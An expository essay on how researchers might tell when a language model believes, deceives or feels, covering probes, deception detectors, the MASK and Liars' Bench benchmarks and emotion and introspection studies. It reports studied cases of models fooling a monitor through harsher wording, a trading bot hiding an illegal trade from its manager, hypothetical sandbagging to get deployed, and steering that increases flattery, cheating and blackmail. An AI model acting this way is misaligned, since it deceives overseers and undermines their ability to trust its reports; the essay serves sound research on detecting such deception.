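If a researcher claims that a feature makes a model recommend a doctor, anyone can check by reading the output. Claims about belief, deception and emotion are harder to check, because they need a criterion for when the state is present, and behaviour alone may not supply one. Suppose a language model writes "The documents are secure" although it has been told in its instructions that someone has broken in. It could write that same sentence whether it is lying, writing dialogue for a character who lies, or obeying what it takes to be an instruction.

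The choice of criterion affects every detector that learns from examples. To train a probe for deception, researchers need activations already labelled "deceptive" or "honest". If the labels follow the wrong criterion, a probe that predicts them accurately has learned the wrong distinction.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

By one criterion, Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts this view for language models. Its example is a programmer who decides that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one Python tool when the project uses another. Correcting this in the prompt often improves the model's answers.

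They argue that any two of belief, desire and action help us infer the third. If a dog wants food and believes nobody is guarding a sandwich, it will probably take the sandwich. If a hungry dog leaves the sandwich alone, perhaps it believes someone is watching.

This inference is harder for language models. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, if any. A model that only converses also takes no actions apart from what it writes, so we can't check its statements against its other actions, as we can when a man says he has no money and then buys a yacht. If a chatbot asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, we have no more reason to treat one statement as its belief than the other.

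Other philosophers think that a belief requires an internal structure that carries its content. Smith and colleagues allow that such a structure may be enough for belief but don't think it is necessary. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from theories of representation: internal states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. But nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions, mostly from models playing games, suggestive but inconclusive.

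An internal description could therefore be correct and still not fix a belief. Suppose two models each contain a state that carries the information "the shop is closed". One model is planning a trip and changes the route because of that state. The other is writing a story about a closed shop, and the state affects nothing it does outside the story. Only the first can plausibly be said to believe that the shop is closed. To fix the belief, a description would have to cover the state's effects on action, probably across many situations.

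Even a complete record of behaviour might not single out one belief. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at work and says that they left their keycard at home. The belief that it is on the bed, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket could each predict the same behaviour, and there may be no further fact about which one the person holds. If so, even a very detailed internal description could not identify an equally detailed belief, because there would be none.

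### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers look for *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start.

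His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a program takes the full computational state of an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, part of the log might read:

- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.

Such a log would be model-independent, because its entries don't mention neurons or directions, and much more detailed than a label such as "chess". Nobody can yet produce one, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Two programs could have the same log but reach their judgements through different computations, and so behave differently in a new position. Chalmers suggests a fuller log could include the mechanism behind each attitude, but this would bring back details specific to one network.

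A log also needs a standard of correctness. Most philosophical theories of mental content rely on *information* (what a state correlates with), *use* (what the state goes on to cause) or both. A probe mainly tests information and steering tests use. The best directions for probing and steering differ, so the two tests can support different answers about which state represents something.

Chalmers considers what existing methods can achieve. One is *causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng and others used in 2022 to find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris", then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought "Paris" back. Apart from the layers just before the output, certain middle layers had the largest effect.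 After they edited the weights there to produce "Rome", the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome looks like a change of belief, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not make the edited model answer "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions. The edit therefore changed some of the behaviour that the belief would explain, but did not determine what the model believes.

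Most of these methods also apply only to belief. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, and it is unclear where researchers would find such examples for goals. Similarly, an SAE feature for "sycophancy" may be active whenever a model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without having a goal of flattering or even a concept of flattery.

A deeper limit comes from *externalism*, the view that the content of a mental state depends partly on the world outside. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid that seems like water but has a different chemical composition. Your double there has beliefs about that liquid, not about water, even though you are both the same inside. If externalism is right, no description of an internal state can fix the full content of a belief, however detailed the description is. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment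 to the description, or settling for *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside. For water, this might be "the clear liquid around here".

Chalmers also tries to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, by proposing *generalised* propositional attitudes. Even a thermostat could have these, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. This makes the criterion easier to meet, but we learn much less from a description that fixes a goal in the thermostat's sense than from one that fixes a desire.

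### Tsvetkov's objections

Tsvetkov's working draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* raises three problems for Chalmers's programme. One is that a probe may read a proposition from a network that doesn't contain it as a unit. Jiahai Feng and others gave a model sentences such as "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". They found that the model adds the same tag to the vectors for "Bob" and "Peru" and a different tag to those for "Alice" and "Laos". A probe can recover who lives where by matching the tags, but no single state inside the network is the proposition that Bob lives in Peru. Tsvetkov compares the tagging to putting the same label on two files, which doesn't merge them into one.

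This is a good objection to the claim that the proposition is a component of the network. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's view, which does not require beliefs to be stored as inner sentences. If the tags determine which country the model names when someone asks about Bob, they serve much of the function of a belief about where he lives.

Tsvetkov's next problem is that internal states and attitudes may not match one to one. Because of superposition, one activation can lie partly along many feature directions, so it may be compatible with many attitudes. One attitude may also involve many directions. Andy Arditi and others reported in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, but later work found a cone of directions involved in refusal. "The model wants to refuse" may therefore not correspond to one internal state. SAEs might reduce the ambiguity by separating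 overlapping features, but Tsvetkov points out that they don't show whether features that are active together form a proposition or merely occur at the same time.

The remaining problem is that a thought log could be endless. If a chess program believes that moving the queen to f8 will win, it arguably also believes that either moving the queen to f8 will win or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers would log only active or important attitudes, but Tsvetkov doubts this will solve the problem. Human beliefs also have endless logical consequences, but people still explain one another's actions by mentioning the few beliefs that matter. The objection therefore seems weaker if the log only has to be useful, not complete.

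Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that methods for mapping directions and circuits onto beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour. But a behavioural criterion still has to distinguish lying from acting, even when the liar and the actor say the same words.

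### Whether deception has a simple internal correlate

*Strategic deception* means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that calling something strategic deception is an *intentional* description, which attributes beliefs and aims. Interpretability mostly produces *algorithmic* descriptions, which explain how a network computes. A deception detector based on understanding the mechanism would need a way to get from algorithmic descriptions to intentional ones.

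Angelou and Smith call the most convenient possibility a *simple correspondence*, where one internal variable tracks the intentional state, as the refusal direction seems to track refusal. They think researchers often assume this will hold for every state of interest, and they describe several alternatives.

| How deception might relate to the computation | Difficulty for a detector |
|---|---|
| It consists of simpler states, such as a goal and a model of what the user believes | Each part also occurs in honest behaviour, so the detector has to recognise the combination |
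| Several mechanisms produce it, perhaps depending on how someone phrases the question | A detector for one mechanism misses the others |
| It is tacit, arising from the computation as a whole | No component exists for the detector to read |

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, illustrates the tacit case. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although the rules contain no reference to them. Like Smith's earlier example of a chess program that finds its moves by searching, this shows only that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

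If deception has no simple correlate, Angelou and Smith suggest studying the abilities a model probably needs in order to deceive. These include pursuing long-term goals, hiding its reasoning, and modelling the world, itself and the user. Models use many of these abilities in ordinary tasks, so researchers can study them without first finding a model that schemes. However, Angelou and Smith are not sure what the research programme should be if deception turns out to be tacit.

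Readers of the post objected that its requirements were too strict. One commenter argued that some beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, probably do have simple correlates, which researchers could use to detect when a model believes one thing and says another. If every case of strategic deception involves lying, a detector that caught all lies would be enough to catch strategic deception. Another commenter expected partial solutions to be very useful in practice even without a general theory.

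Smith answered that evidence about fixed facts may not extend to beliefs such as "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws". He also doubted that all strategic deception involves lying, since a model could say whatever the user wants to hear without representing whether it is true. But he conceded that the post may have overstated its doubts about simple correspondences, and that a supervised probe for one undesirable behaviour might work without a solution to the general problem.

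That concession is important, but researchers still need a criterion. Even if they can build a deception detector without a theory of deception, they need some real cases of deception to test it. As Smith noted, even labelling an output as a lie assumes something about what the model believes.

### Why labelled cases of deception are hard to obtain

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They adapt a scale from research on animals to show what such an example requires.

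| Level | Example from nature or human life | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | A network always produces images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones |
| Conditioned | A dog has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden | A model has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice |
| Strategic | A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude | A model underperforms in a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

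An observer has to change the situation to distinguish conditioned deception from strategic deception. If the dog's owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining anyway, it is probably following a habit. The same question arises about a model in an earlier experiment. The model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model might have been planning to hide something or might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they would want further tests.

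Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false answer is deceptive. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, and alongside the dialogue it described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

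Smith and colleagues asked several of Google's models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. The larger and newer models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as implausible, and much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. The questions themselves may have raised this suspicion, so the answers don't prove that Gemini regarded the White House scene as fiction while it was answering the President.

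A widely used test about insider trading has a similar problem. A model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives an illegal tip, and may trade on it and then hide this from its manager. If it hides the trade's basis, it deceives the manager within the story, but it is unclear whether it is trying to deceive anyone outside the story.

A model may sometimes give a false answer because it is following instructions. An early version of the Liars' Bench dataset included a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a claim that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a competent deceiver would not reveal. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably refusing while still following the instruction to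 give a letter, though it might have tried to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation. The developers have since revised this part of the dataset.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this identity. By contrast, when Gemini was playing characters from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. Gemini also gave up the Qwen identity more easily when it had been told to "pretend" to be Qwen than when it had simply been told that it was Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen would be false but sincere, though a researcher who knows what Gemini normally says might call it a lie.

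These errors can make a bad detector score well on a test. Suppose 100 responses in the test are labelled "deceptive", but 90 are fiction and ten are strategic lies. A detector that flags all the fiction and misses every strategic lie would still catch 90 per cent of the labelled cases.

One remedy is to use the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can be fairly confident in labeling its answer deceptive. However, a detector tested only on such cases might respond to written statements of intent and miss deception that the model never puts into words.

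Researchers can also train a belief into a model using invented documents and then look for lies about it. But they still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is the original problem. Stewart Slocum and others found that this training sometimes fails, especially when the intended belief is implausible.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act, such as coding agents, because their actions can contradict their statements. But realistic settings offer more competing explanations for the same behaviour. They don't think the problem is insurmountable, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some intelligent animals.

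### Probes for truth and deception

Despite these problems, probes can reach high scores. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and others trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, and another used simple role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including the insider trading scenario. Depending on the test set, their probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the responses labelled deceptive.

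The result shows that a direction learned from simple instructions can predict the labels in quite different scenarios. It doesn't show that the direction fixes strategic deception, because the labels depend on an assumed answer to the question about role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and others did not consider the probe reliable enough to be a robust defence.

Even with perfect labels, a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 of every million responses were deceptive and the detector performed as it did in the tests, it would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive.

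How well lie detectors perform also depends on the kind of lie. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and others released in 2025, contains more than 70,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models. It varies what the lie is about and why the model tells it. The detectors they tested consistently missed some kinds, especially lies that a reader couldn't recognise from the transcript alone. A detector that reads internal states would be most useful for those lies.

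Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested earlier probes that seemed to distinguish true statements from false ones and found that they often failed on negated statements. A probe that scores both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true measures something other than truth, even if it does well on the sentences used to train it.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for saying that an internal state represents a belief. The Othello-playing network is a good test case, since researchers know the true state of the board at every move. Kenneth Li and others trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

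| Condition | What it requires | How the Othello probe does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth on matters the model can be expected to know | Well: a nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares |
| Coherence | The contents fit together logically | Partly by design: the probe must choose one state for each square, so it cannot call a square both black and white |
| Uniformity | The model represents truth in the same way across subjects | Untested: the probe covers one game |
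| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Well: after researchers changed the recorded colour of a square, the model's moves suited the altered board |

This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it includes an intervention. It supports attributing a belief-like state about one board, but it doesn't identify a general mark of belief that we could look for in other models. Tsvetkov also cites work suggesting that the network relies on many small rules, such as updating three squares whenever a certain move follows a certain arrangement. A probe could reconstruct an accurate board from these rules even if the network had no unified representation of it.

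Transferring a probe to another model doesn't show what the probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes kept most of their performance after translation, but the labels recorded whether an answer was true, not whether the model believed it. For a question that the models get wrong, the output of a probe that tracked belief should differ from the label. The transfer therefore shows only that the models share something that predicts true answers, which may not be belief.

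### Emotion, introspection and the global workspace

Studies of emotion usually begin with labels for emotions in text. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel particular emotions, and used its activations to find a direction for each emotion. Adding these directions during other tasks changed the model's preferences and how often it flattered users, cheated or blackmailed people.

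These are causal effects on behaviour, and the researchers call them "functional emotions". They state that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything. The labels come from what characters in stories feel, so they establish that a direction carries the concept of an emotion, but not that the model is in that emotional state, because a model can represent someone else's fear without being afraid. Researchers have successfully mapped emotion directions between vision-language models, but this doesn't remove the limitation.

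Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided part of the labelling problem in a 2025 study of *introspection*, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. He found a direction for a concept, added it to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he chose the concept, he knew the right answer without inferring it from behaviour. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

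In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the activations from before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

The model succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials, and the same direction was present in the trials that failed, so the direction is far from determining what the model will report. The experiment establishes which direction was injected more securely than it establishes that the model had a particular thought. Lindsey does not claim that the results show subjective experience.

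The idea of a *global workspace* comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and others applied this idea to the directions that the Jacobian lens finds in Claude. Steering along such directions changes which words a model produces, which is evidence about what the directions do but not about whether the model experiences anything.

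Being widely available inside a network is a functional property, so an internal description could in principle fix it. The description could also fix experience if the workspace theory is true and applies to artificial systems, but interventions on activations cannot establish that by themselves. Chalmers similarly argues that a thought log could rely on functional criteria to record beliefs and goals, but that extending it to conscious experiences would also require a theory of which physical or computational states give rise to them.
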